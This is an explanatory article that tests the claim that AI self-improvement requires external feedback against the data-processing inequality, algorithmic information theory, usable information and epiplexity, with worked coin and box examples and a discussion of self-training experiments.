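# Does AI Self-Improvement Need External Feedback? Answers from Information Theory and Control Theory

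## What is the claim that self-improvement needs external feedback?

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence is a process in which a system changes itself in a way that raises its performance on a stated criterion. For example, a language model improves itself if it writes its own practice problems, trains on them and then scores higher in mathematics. So does a program that rewrites its own code and then runs faster. If each improved system is also better at making the next improvement, the process is called recursive self-improvement, which some writers expect to make AI far more capable than humans.

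Some researchers and commentators argue that no system can improve itself by internal computation alone, and that improvement requires measurement and correction from outside. They draw on information theory, which describes limits on what a system can learn by reprocessing information it already has, and on control theory, the engineering study of how to keep a machine or process on target.

### Models, training and feedback

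Most of the recent dispute concerns language models. A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a cycle in which the model makes mistakes on examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it performs better. The first stage of training uses billions or trillions of examples. Later stages refine the model, and in these developers increasingly use synthetic data, which is generated by software.

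In reinforcement learning, one of these later methods, the model produces an output and receives a reward, which is a score for how desirable the output is. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward may reflect human preferences, or it may come from a verifier, which is anything that judges whether an output is correct, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a person or another model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "verifier" more narrowly, for mechanisms with a guarantee of soundness, and calls the rest judges.

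Self-training means updating a model's weights on data that the model generated. For example, a developer might have a model write solutions to ten thousand programming problems and then train it on those solutions. If a verifier first removes the wrong solutions, its results influence the new weights. The argument that self-improvement needs external feedback applies most strongly when nothing removes them and the model trains on its own unchecked work.

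The chapter summary of Åström and Murray's control textbook defines feedback as two systems each influencing the other. For example, a heater warms a room, and the room's temperature switches the heater on or off. Reinforcement learning is also a feedback loop, since outputs earn rewards, rewards change weights, and weights produce the next outputs. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) calls reinforcement learning a special case of cybernetics, the older science of control and communication. External feedback is a signal about a system's performance that the system's current state does not determine.

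### Information in bits

Information theory gives "information" a unit. The entropy of an uncertain quantity X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the values that X can take and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

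I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose someone flips a fair coin in the next room, and a witness who is right nine times in ten shouts the result. The listener starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and ends with 0.47, so the shout carries 0.53 bits about the coin. A witness who shouts at random supplies none.

In the argument about AI, the hidden coin stands for whatever determines which answers are right, and the shout stands for the training data. In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) write X for the source of correctness, D for the data and Z for the trained weights. I(X;Z) is the number of bits of information the weights contain about X.

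### The four premises

The argument has four numbered premises, the last of which follows from the other three if they hold.

1. Improvement is relative to a criterion that the system does not already meet.
2. Moving reliably towards that criterion takes information about where the system falls short.
3. The system's own computation adds no such information.
4. So the information must come from outside the system.

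Few people dispute the first. A model that starts to answer in shorter sentences has changed, but whether it has improved depends on what someone wanted from it. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement so that some evaluator always determines what "better" means. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, similarly argues that feedback gives learning its direction, and that without it there is only self-modification.

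The word "reliably" matters in the second premise because random changes can sometimes help. If a program makes a thousand random edits to itself, a few may be useful, but usually most are harmful, and the program keeps both kinds unless something shows which ones help. Choosing among the edits adds information, and the amount can be measured. A person who picks one output from 1,024 samples adds at most ten bits, a figure from Gwern's essay *AI Cannibalism*, because ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one item among 1,024. Control theory also supports the premise. A heater that runs on a timer, with no thermometer, cannot compensate for an open window.

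The third premise rests on the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about what the data describe. In a self-training loop with no other input, the old weights generate the data and the data produce the new weights. Li and colleagues conclude that the new weights can hold no more information about X than the old ones did. Adding random numbers inside the loop does not help, because they are independent of X. The LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self-improvement* criticizes the argument but grants that a person who has not seen a coin flip cannot build a more intelligent successor that knows how the coin landed.

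The same post adds that there may be many inferences an AI could draw from what it knows but hasn't yet drawn. I think the argument is weakest here, and the problem is the word "information".

In the third premise, "information" means bits about the world, which is what the theorem covers. In the second, it may include things the system could work out for itself. Someone who knows the rules of multiplication but has never multiplied 187 by 243 lacks no fact about the world, yet can't give the answer before calculating it. If information includes answers like this, the third premise is false as it stands. If it doesn't, the second premise is too strong, because a system could improve without receiving the information it is supposed to need. *AI Cannibalism* makes a related criticism, that the inequality "means much less than meets the eye".

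### Three meanings of "external"

The fourth premise is also ambiguous. A signal can be external because it carries new information about the world, because the learner cannot alter it, or because something other than the learner's weights computes it.

A model learning multiplication on a computer with no network connection could have its answers marked by a calculator program that it cannot edit. The marks would come from outside the model's weights and the model could not tamper with them, but they would contain no new information about the world, because the rules of arithmetic already determine every product. If the model could edit the calculator, the marks would still be computed outside its weights, but it could tamper with them. If a frozen copy of the model from last week replaced the calculator, the model could not alter the copy, but the marks would come from its own earlier weights.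 A thermometer would provide new information about the world, even if the model could overwrite the reading afterwards.

Writers define external feedback differently. Li and colleagues call a signal S external if it influences which outputs are kept for training and the model's current output distribution does not determine it by itself. Their formal condition is I(X;S|D) > 0, meaning S carries information about X beyond what the data D already hold. They also require that S not drift along with the model. This definition combines the informational meaning with the requirement of independence, but a signal can meet one without the other. If X is only arithmetic, the calculator's marks carry zero bits on a strict reading, although Li and colleagues list executable verifiers among their examples.

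Schaul defines a closed system as one with no inputs or outputs, and describes an imaginary one that contains both a model and a proof checker. Zenil (2026), however, in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, treats a proof checker as external, because it can reject a proof without consulting the model's confidence. So Schaul's claim that a closed system can improve vastly beyond its initial data and Li and colleagues' claim that a closed system cannot gain information are mostly about different kinds of systems.

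### Two meanings of "closed loop"

Control engineers call a loop closed if it uses measurements of the result to choose the next action, and open if it doesn't. LibreTexts' *Introduction* gives home heating as a familiar example of a closed loop. Machine-learning writers often use "closed" to mean nearly the opposite. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) calls a loop closed when the model trains only on its own outputs, as do Li and colleagues. A heating system that measures the room's temperature is therefore closed to a control engineer but "information-open" in Li and colleagues' terms.

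Surveys of self-improvement add to the confusion by using "closed loop" in other senses. Chen and colleagues call a loop closed when no human reviews the changes. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a "closed-loop lifecycle" that may include teacher models and outside verifiers, as long as it runs automatically. From here on, "closed loop" has the engineer's meaning, and "sealed system" means a system that receives no information from outside.

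### Who makes the argument, and what seems to contradict it

*Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?*, a Mind Matters article by the engineer Eric Holloway, makes an early and bold version of the claim. Holloway argues that AI is a form of processing and that processing cannot increase the information in a dataset, so progress requires more data. He adds that chips limit how fast machines can digest data and cannot go on improving for ever, and he concludes that unlimited self-improving AI is impossible. The theorem covers only the first part of this argument. The rest is a forecast about hardware, and it would apply equally to a system with plenty of outside feedback.

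Later versions of the claim are based on model collapse, the loss of diversity and accuracy that can occur when generations of models train on their predecessors' output. *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (2025) argues that an influx from an external reservoir is necessary, and almost sufficient, to keep self-training stable. In popular versions, such as Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026), the claim is that models need a constant supply of human-generated data. Zenil rejects this version because a sensor reading or a failed experiment can correct a model as well as human text can. Zenil's own claim has also become narrower. An earlier version of the paper set out to prove that collapse must follow if the share of outside signal in training tends to zero. In the current version, Zenil shows that the share can tend to zero without collapse,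 and asks instead whether the system keeps some channel through which independent evidence can correct it.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, reach a similar view while building a self-improving system. Their model plays every role in its own improvement, with no stronger model to teach it, but the evaluator is outside the loop and the model cannot modify it. They distinguish fields where a model already has most of the competence and can improve by using it better from fields where the competence is absent and new knowledge must be added. Of the 45 recent systems they surveyed, 69% improve against a target that a machine can check.

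Li and colleagues also report a failure from their own work. They trained a judge model to infer what a user wanted and assess replies accordingly, then trained each new version on the previous version's judgements. The replies being assessed stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all. This fits the argument well, but it is a brief account of one unfinished project. It shows that a judge can drift without external feedback, which is a weaker claim than that no process can improve without it.

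An experiment at Apple is evidence against this claim. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems. They ran no tests and removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, then trained the model on the remaining solutions, correct or not. Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from solving 42.4% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench v6 on the first attempt to solving 55.3%. All six models in the study improved.

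Zhang and colleagues tested whether better sampling settings alone could match the gain from training. They took the model before this training and varied its temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. The procedure did have some outside input, since people supplied the problems and chose the settings for generating the solutions. But no signal about whether any solution was correct entered the training data, and the model still became better at programming. Zhang and colleagues infer that existing models have abilities that ordinary use does not bring out. Other researchers study a related effect called sharpening, in which training shifts a model's probability towards answers that it already rates highly. If that happened here, the data-processing inequality still holds, but the third premise needs restating.

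## What does the data-processing inequality forbid?

Under the data-processing inequality, a system cannot learn a fact about the world by reprocessing data that do not settle it, whatever method of processing it uses. The inequality measures information in bits, so one can calculate how much a self-training loop has lost and how much an outside signal could add.

### The theorem and its proof

Three quantities form a chain X → Y → Z if Z depends on X only through Y. For example, X might be how a coin landed, Y a witness's note of the result and Z a copy of the note by someone who never saw the coin. The copyist may make random slips, as long as they have nothing to do with the coin. In symbols, the condition is I(X;Z|Y) = 0, which means that Z has no bits about X to offer someone who already knows Y. In any such chain,

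I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information. This rule splits the information in two sources into what one carries alone and what the other adds, and it works in either order:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The right-hand sides must be equal, and I(X;Z|Y) is zero, so

I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

Mutual information is never negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). The last term is the information lost, measured in bits about the coin that someone who has read the copy could still get from the original note. This loss can be zero, in which case the copy holds as much information about the coin as the original. The theorem therefore permits a loop that runs forever without losing information, so it does not by itself imply model collapse.

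### A worked example

Suppose a model has stored the results of 1,000 fair coin flips, and each record has a 90% chance of being right. Each record then carries 0.531 bits of information about its flip.

The model now writes out its records and retrains on them, and the retraining flips 5% of them at random. A record ends up wrong if exactly one of the two errors has hit it, since two errors cancel out:

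0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14.

A record that is wrong 14% of the time carries 0.416 bits. Another round of the same retraining leaves 0.329.

Suppose instead that the model keeps its original records and someone takes one new look at each coin. The new look is also right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the old ones. The look and the record agree on 82% of the coins. For those coins, the chance of error is 1.2%, which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty per coin. They disagree on the other 18%, which leaves a full bit. The average uncertainty is 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.258 bits, so the record and the look together provide 0.742 bits of information per coin. The look alone would provide 0.531 bits to someone with no records, but it adds only 0.211 here because it mostly repeats information already in the records.

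### Generative Containment

Chenxu Wang and colleagues apply the theorem to self-training in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* and call the result Generative Containment. They write Pₜ for the model's parameters, or weights, at round t, and X for the capability that the model is trying to acquire. In each round the model generates data Qₜ, and a training procedure turns Pₜ and Qₜ into new parameters Pₜ₊₁. This gives the chain

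X → Pₜ → (Pₜ, Qₜ) → Pₜ₊₁.

The data come from the old parameters and random sampling, so they add nothing about X to what the parameters already hold. In symbols, I(Pₜ,Qₜ;X) = I(Pₜ;X). The new parameters come from that pair, so

I(Pₜ₊₁;X) ≤ I(Pₜ;X).

The same step applies in every round, so no later model can hold more information about X than the first one did. This is true of any training algorithm and any way of generating data, and also of two models that set each other problems, if Pₜ stands for both sets of weights. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the bound does not describe how a loop uses the information it starts with or when that information runs out.

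The derivation rests on several assumptions, and real training systems often break them:

- The model generates data from its parameters and random numbers alone. Outside prompts break this if whoever wrote them knew something about X. A set of programming problems shows a model what kinds of program people want, even without the solutions.
- The training step uses only the old parameters and the generated data. Labels break this, as does a verifier whose verdicts depend on X. A person who watches the test scores and stops training at the best round breaks it too.
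- The random numbers are independent of X. If a developer trains with eight different random seeds and keeps the model that scores best, the choice can add up to three bits.
- The parameters are the system's only memory. If the original data stay on disk, training can return to them. In the coin example, a model that kept its first set of records could get from 0.416 bits back to 0.531.
- The system uses no tool with its own access to X. Web search and laboratory instruments break this assumption.

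If an outside signal S does enter, the ceiling rises by whatever the signal adds:

I(Pₜ₊₁;X) ≤ I(Pₜ;X) + I(X;S|Pₜ,Qₜ).

A pass-or-fail verdict adds at most 1 bit of information, and much less if the result is predictable. For example, a test that the model's programs pass 99% of the time adds at most 0.08 bits per program.

The two training loops in the same paper show how hard the assumptions are to meet. In the run that motivates the bound, an answer counts as correct only if it matches the true answer, so outside information enters in every round. Wang and colleagues' own method, ATRI, needs no true answers because the model marks its answers by majority vote. But ATRI also weights the training examples with a small helper model, which starts each round from a version trained on a large collection of text. The helper could carry information about X that the main model lacks.

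### What counts as X

The bound is informative only if X could have turned out differently, as a coin flip or a user's preferences could. The product of 187 and 243 is fixed, so its entropy is zero and the bound becomes 0 ≤ 0.

The theorem still holds in that case, but it forbids nothing. A sealed system could go from getting every multiplication wrong to getting every one right without violating the theorem. The theorem also can't explain why a proof checker helps a model learn mathematics, since the checker's verdicts also count as zero bits.

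The data-processing inequality may not hold if a defender of the argument counts the product as uncertain to a model that has not worked it out, because this changes what "information" measures. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) measure the information Y gives about X by how much better an agent with particular beliefs and limited data predicts X after seeing Y. They show that this measure does not obey the inequality.

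In one of their examples, an agent wrongly believes that two unrelated quantities tend to match. If these are two fair coins, their true mutual information is zero, but seeing one coin makes the agent's predictions of the other worse by 0.085 bits. Hiding that coin would undo the harm, so discarding data helps here. Under a weak assumption about its beliefs, the agent can still gain no more than the true mutual information.

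So the inequality supports the third premise (that a system's own computation adds no information) only for facts that could have been otherwise, such as what a customer wants or how a new drug affects the liver.

### The same limit for programs

Algorithmic information theory has a version of the limit that doesn't use probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million ones has very low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity of about a million bits.

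Suppose a deterministic program p starts with no input and someone stops it after n steps. To reconstruct everything in its memory at that point, one needs only the program and the number n. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n digits, so

K(memory after n steps) ≤ K(p) + log₂ n + smaller terms.

After a million steps the gain is at most about 20 bits, and after 10²⁰ steps about 66.

Some writers leave out the log n term. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that no closed system without true randomness can increase in Kolmogorov complexity. McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes Peter de Blanc's counterexample to a similar claim. In it, a machine builds a copy of itself with a model number one higher, and each copy does the same. The line of descendants is infinite, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so at some point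 a machine must build one more complex than itself. The gain is tiny, since even the millionth machine's model number takes only about 20 bits. McCabe accepts the example and gives the correct rule, that the complexity of an output is at most that of the program plus that of its input, plus a small constant.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proved related results in 1974, known as non-growth or information conservation. They concern the information that one object holds about another, measured by how much the first shortens the description of the second. A computation can increase this information by no more than roughly the length of its program. Random numbers hardly help, because the chance that they add m bits is at most about 2⁻ᵐ. For example, a program that guesses a 20-bit password by tossing coins has about one chance in a million of getting it right. Unlike the data-processing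 inequality, which describes an average over many possible worlds, Levin's results apply to a single case, such as one person's password.

### Mahoney's bound on self-improving programs

In 2008 Matt Mahoney, who works on data compression, used this kind of reasoning to derive a limit on self-improving programs. Yampolskiy (2015) sets out the definitions in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. A goal is a function G that gives each output a numerical score. A program has that goal if its score keeps rising as it gets more time. One program improves on another, roughly, if both have goal G and the first scores higher within some time limit. A recursively self-improving program can output a successor that improves on it, and every successor can do the same.

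Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program in such a sequence grows no faster than log n, because the first program and the number n are again enough to reconstruct the nth. Yampolskiy concludes that recursive self-improvement is possible in theory but would bring very little knowledge in practice.

The result depends on Mahoney's definition of recursive self-improvement. In a message that Denis (2008) quotes in *A model of RSI*, a thread on the SL4 mailing list, Mahoney wrote that the process uses no external information beyond what was available at the start, and that the improving agents must know their goal and how to test their progress towards it. Mahoney therefore counted the use of computers to design faster computers, but not machine learning or human education.

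The same definitions also provide evidence that a system can improve on a criterion forever with almost no new information, if it already contains that criterion and a way to measure itself against it. In Mahoney's infinite sequence of programs, each program improves on the one before, yet their complexity hardly grows. Mahoney also wrote a working example, which he called "rather trivial".

Complexity is a poor measure of ability. McCabe points out that a billion computers may be little more complex than one, though together they can do far more. *Complexity and Intelligence* adds that the fastest way to raise a system's complexity is to feed it random bits, which teach it no mathematics. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self-improvement* makes a similar point about prediction, that a short program can specify an ideal reasoner, while a bad reasoner may need a long one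 because a full description has to include all its particular mistakes.

Yampolskiy also sketches a more direct proof that self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption. This argument treats a program's ability as everything it could eventually bring about, including through its successors. Yudkowsky mocks that definition in his essay because it would make Einstein's mother a great physicist.

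Yudkowsky also asks whether outside input would help a sealed system with mathematics. No program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky that flashes the right answers to this problem. An AI that could not check the answers would have no reason to believe them, unless its designers had built it to do so. A sealed system with unlimited memory could also write out every sensory experience it might have, along with its own reactions, and learn whatever mathematics it could from them. No real computer could do this, so the argument is about what is possible in principle. But it suggests that information about the outside world matters much less in mathematics than in a field like medicine.

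### Do symbolic methods escape the inequality?

In an early version of the 2026 paper on the limits of self-improvement, Zenil argued that methods that look for explicit rules, instead of fitting statistical patterns, could escape the data-processing inequality. These methods search for computer programs that reproduce the data, favouring short ones. Zenil's version, the Coding Theorem Method, runs many small Turing machines (simple idealised computers) and counts how many produce a given output. It treats outputs that many machines produce as simple.

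Zenil reasoned that the theorem covers only results computed from the data alone, but this learner also uses a ranking of all possible programs by length. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, for example, it would find the program "print the even numbers" and predict 10 and 12, which are not in the data.

The flaw is that the ranking does not depend on which rule produced the data. It would be the same if the true sequence continued with 9, so it carries no information about the true rule. Suppose one short rule and one long rule both fit. If short rules produce 99% of such sequences, the learner will usually be right to choose the short one, but it had only 0.08 bits of uncertainty to begin with. If each kind produces half of them, the uncertainty is a full bit, and preferring short rules does not reduce it.

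In the later version, Zenil and co-authors withdraw the claim. They state the inequality for a learner with both observations and fixed background information, and accept that the Coding Theorem Method is subject to both this bound and Levin's. They now claim that, with limited computing time, one search method may find a rule that another misses, even though both have the same data.

The early version also let the learner use results from interventions, which are experiments that change something and record the effect. Unlike the short-program preference, those results can add information about the world.

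### Accuracy, speed and usefulness

The inequality limits the number of bits, which does not track the number of correct answers. In the coin example, the second look raised the information from 0.531 to 0.742 bits, but the model's best guess is still right only 90% of the time. The look and the record are both right for 81% of all the coins, and guessing when they disagree adds another 9%. The extra information only helps the model judge which records to trust.

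Accuracy can also rise with no new information or outside signal. Suppose the model knows that each record is 90% reliable, and it chooses its answers at random, following the record nine times in ten and giving the opposite answer otherwise. It is then right 82% of the time. If it instead always gives the answer it considers more likely, which is a simple case of sharpening, it is right 90% of the time.

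A single bit from outside can also greatly improve the model's accuracy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all 1,000 records are inverted, with heads and tails swapped. The records still contain about 530 bits of information about the coins, but the model can't guess any one coin with better than 50% accuracy. If someone tells it whether the records are inverted, its accuracy rises to 90%.

The theorem doesn't limit speed either. A comment under *Contra Anton* compares two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself. One version has played a single game and the other 10²⁰. They have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, because their source code differs only in the number of games to play. But the experienced version can play well immediately, while the other would first have to play all those games. Limits on speed have to come from elsewhere.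 Yampolskiy describes a program that speeds up other programs and then works on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain.

Processing can make data more useful without adding information. The language model BERT turns a sentence into long lists of numbers. Under mild conditions, these contain exactly as much information about any task as the sentence does. But Pimentel and Cotterell observe that the numbers are much more useful than the raw sentence as input to other models. The benefit depends on the learner. In their tests on grammar, BERT's numbers made predictions worse when there was very little training data. Researchers have proposed measures of what a learner with limited computation can extract from data, including accessible information and epiplexity. These measures can increase while the mutual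 information stays the same.

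## How can computation improve a system that receives no new information?

A system that receives no new information can still improve by working out answers that its data already determine. For example, the rules stored in an offline chess program determine which moves win, but the program has to calculate to find them. The data-processing inequality allows this because it describes an observer with unlimited computing power, who would already have drawn every conclusion from the data.

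### The unlimited observer

Mutual information is defined as if anyone who knows Y also knows everything that follows from Y, however long it would take to work out. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. These have high mutual information with an opponent's plans, because unlimited computation could decipher them, but they are useless to someone who can't decipher them.

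The unlimited observer is already certain of every mathematical truth, so the inequality sets no limit on learning a fixed product such as 187 × 243. It does apply to multiplication as a general skill, but it rules out very little. Suppose someone draws two three-digit numbers at random and asks a model for their product. The product is uncertain in advance, but the question contains all the information needed to determine it, so a perfect answer is consistent with the inequality.

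Abramsky (2014), in *Two Puzzles About Computation*, asks why people compute. They seem to do it to get information they didn't have, but in Shannon's theory computation can't increase information. Abramsky suggests that computation makes implicit knowledge explicit. Someone with a program and its input already has a description of the output, such as "3 × 5", and running the program gives the numeral 15. What counts as progress depends on the user, since someone looking for prime factors starts with 15 and wants 3 × 5. Abramsky adds that no established theory yet explains this systematically.

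### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers have the same problem with logic. A common way to measure the information in a statement is by the possibilities it rules out. "The coin landed heads" rules out tails, while "the coin landed heads or tails" rules out nothing and so carries no information. The conclusion of a valid argument rules out only what the premises together already rule out. By this measure, no one can learn anything new from a valid argument. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction", because people obviously do learn from logic and mathematics.

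*The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009) reviews several attempts to explain the scandal away. Carl Hempel held that a theorem is new only in a psychological sense, because we had not noticed that our assumptions implied it. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that in a suitable notation we could see by inspection that a conclusion follows. A truth table is one such notation. It lists every combination of true and false for the basic statements in an argument, and anyone can check it line by line. But each extra basic statement doubles the table's length, so an argument with 50 of them needs about 10¹⁵ lines, far too many for a person to inspect.

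Hintikka's own solution was to distinguish surface information from depth information. As Hintikka explains in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, some possibilities that a statement seems to leave open are actually impossible, but it takes reasoning to discover this. Under surface information, these possibilities count as open until someone eliminates them, so surface information grows with reasoning. Depth information excludes them from the start, so reasoning never changes it. Shannon's mutual information behaves like depth information.

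D'Agostino and Floridi object that Hintikka's distinction makes no difference in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The two kinds of information are equal there, so by his account reasoning still adds nothing, even though the 10¹⁵-line table belongs to this logic. They propose grading arguments by their use of "virtual information", or temporary assumptions that the premises don't contain. For example, suppose a match is cancelled if it rains and also if it doesn't. To prove that the match is cancelled, one assumes first rain and then no rain, and reaches the same conclusion both times. Allowing deeper nesting of these assumptions makes more conclusions provable, but finding the proofs takes more computation.

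The statistician I. J. Good, who also wrote an early account of the intelligence explosion, called a probability "dynamic" if it can change through thought alone. For example, a chess position already determines the result of perfect play. A player might still put the chance of winning at 50%, then find a strong sacrifice after ten minutes of analysis and raise the estimate to 90%, even though the position is the same.

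### Learning by thinking

People can learn without new observations, for example by doing a thought experiment or explaining a subject to themselves. Lombrozo (2024), in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, calls this "learning by thinking" and argues that minds have to build the knowledge they need on demand because they have limited resources and changing goals.

*Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Han, Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares people with language models. It cites a 1989 study by Chi and colleagues in which students who more often explained worked examples to themselves did better on later problems. This is weak evidence that explaining caused the better results, since better students may explain more.

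Language models provide more direct evidence. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Han and colleagues report that Tree-of-Thoughts, a method that has the model explore and assess many partial solutions, raised the success rate from 4% to 74%. The four numbers already determine which combinations work, so the model needed no further facts. But people designed the search procedure, so the model did not achieve this entirely by itself.

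The search also left the model's weights unchanged, so the model would have to search just as long on the next puzzle. Self-improvement requires the system to keep some of the benefit. For example, it could train on the solutions it found until it could produce similar ones without a long search.

### Accessible information

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) define "accessible information" in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, a later version of Zenil's paper on self-improvement. They introduce the concept with a simple search.

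Imagine a row of n closed boxes. One contains a 1 and the rest contain 0, and M is the position of the 1, with every position equally likely. The contents of the whole row determine M, so they carry log₂ n bits about it. A learner that has opened only b boxes either has found the 1 or knows that it is in one of the other n − b. If T_b is the record of what the learner has seen, then

I(M;T_b) = log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b),

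where the last term counts as zero when b = n. With eight boxes, this gives:

| Boxes opened | Chance of having found the 1 | Average uncertainty left | Information about M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| 4 | 50% | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 8 | 100% | 0 bits | 3 bits |

After opening four boxes, the learner has found the 1 half the time. If it hasn't, four positions remain, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty is 1 bit. The row carries 3 bits about M throughout.

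The general definition replaces the number of boxes with a computing budget b. Let D be the data, B the learner's background information and 𝒜_b the set of procedures that the budget allows. The accessible information is what the best of these procedures can extract:

I_b^acc(M;D,B) = sup I(M;A(D,B)), over all A in 𝒜_b.

A larger budget never reduces this quantity, but the data-processing inequality limits it to at most I(M;D,B).

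The boxes illustrate thinking imperfectly, because opening one is more like reading another page of a book than reasoning about pages already read. But the general definition also covers reasoning. For example, an hour of computation might reveal almost nothing about the contents of an encrypted message, whatever procedure is used, while a million years might reveal everything.

But the definition assumes the best procedure within the budget and leaves out the computation needed to find it. It also gives zero for a single fixed answer, such as the product 187 × 243, because the upper limit is zero there too. Measuring progress in arithmetic therefore requires treating the questions as random draws. Zenil and colleagues use accessible information to distinguish what the data contain from what a limited procedure can extract, and do not offer it as a universal measure.

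### Usable information

Xu and colleagues limit the observer in a different way, by specifying which methods of prediction it may use. They call this set of methods a predictive family, 𝒱. Each method f sees x and gives a probability to every possible value of Y. The penalty for a prediction is −log₂ of the probability that the method gave to what actually happened, so a 50% prediction costs 1 bit and a certain, correct one costs nothing. H_𝒱(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that methods in the family can achieve, and H_𝒱(Y|∅) is the lowest they can achieve without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

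I_𝒱(X→Y) = H_𝒱(Y|∅) − H_𝒱(Y|X).

If the family contains every possible method, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can increase it.

For example, suppose X is the result of two fair coin flips and Y is whether they match. The two flips determine Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Now restrict the observer to linear predictors, which give each coin a weight and add up the results. Neither coin alone helps predict whether the two match, so no choice of weights does better than always predicting 50%, and the usable information is zero.

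A program that has access only to the two coins' results could then replace the first result with a 1 if the coins match and a 0 if they don't. A linear predictor can now get the answer directly from that value, so the usable information has risen from 0 to 1 bit.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks, whose internal representations can contain plenty of information in a form too complicated for a linear predictor to use. Xu and colleagues' own example is decryption. A program that reads ordinary language can get almost no usable information about a text's subject from the encrypted version, but a lot from the decrypted one.

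Unlike ordinary mutual information, which is the same in both directions, usable information can depend on direction. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard, so the primes can provide far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

Xu and colleagues require every family to include the option of ignoring X, so usable information is never negative. Pimentel and Cotterell propose a measure that can be negative, but they prove that, under certain conditions, it approaches usable information as the agent's data grow without limit. Usable information therefore describes the best a kind of model could do after unlimited training, and a model partway through training may get much less information from X.

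### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that usable information has two shortcomings. It limits how long a prediction method can take to run, but not how long it takes to find one. It also measures only how unpredictable the data remain, when the amount of structure the model has picked up is often what matters for learning. The paper proposes a measure of that structure called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity.

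Their definition considers every program P that can assign a probability to the data X within T steps of computation. It selects the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. The two parts of the minimum are

S_T(X) = |P*|, the epiplexity, and

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the time-bounded entropy.

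Epiplexity measures the patterns worth learning with a given compute budget, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random. A million coin flips have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. An endlessly repeated 01 has little of either.

Finzi and colleagues prove that computation can increase time-bounded entropy. Their proof uses a pseudorandom generator G, a program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. No efficient algorithm can distinguish its output from coin flips, except with a negligible advantage ε(k). "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If U_k is the random seed and c is a constant, then for an efficient observer

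n − 2 − nε(k) < H_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ n + c

S_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ c + nε(k).

Suppose a pseudorandom generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the output, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved.

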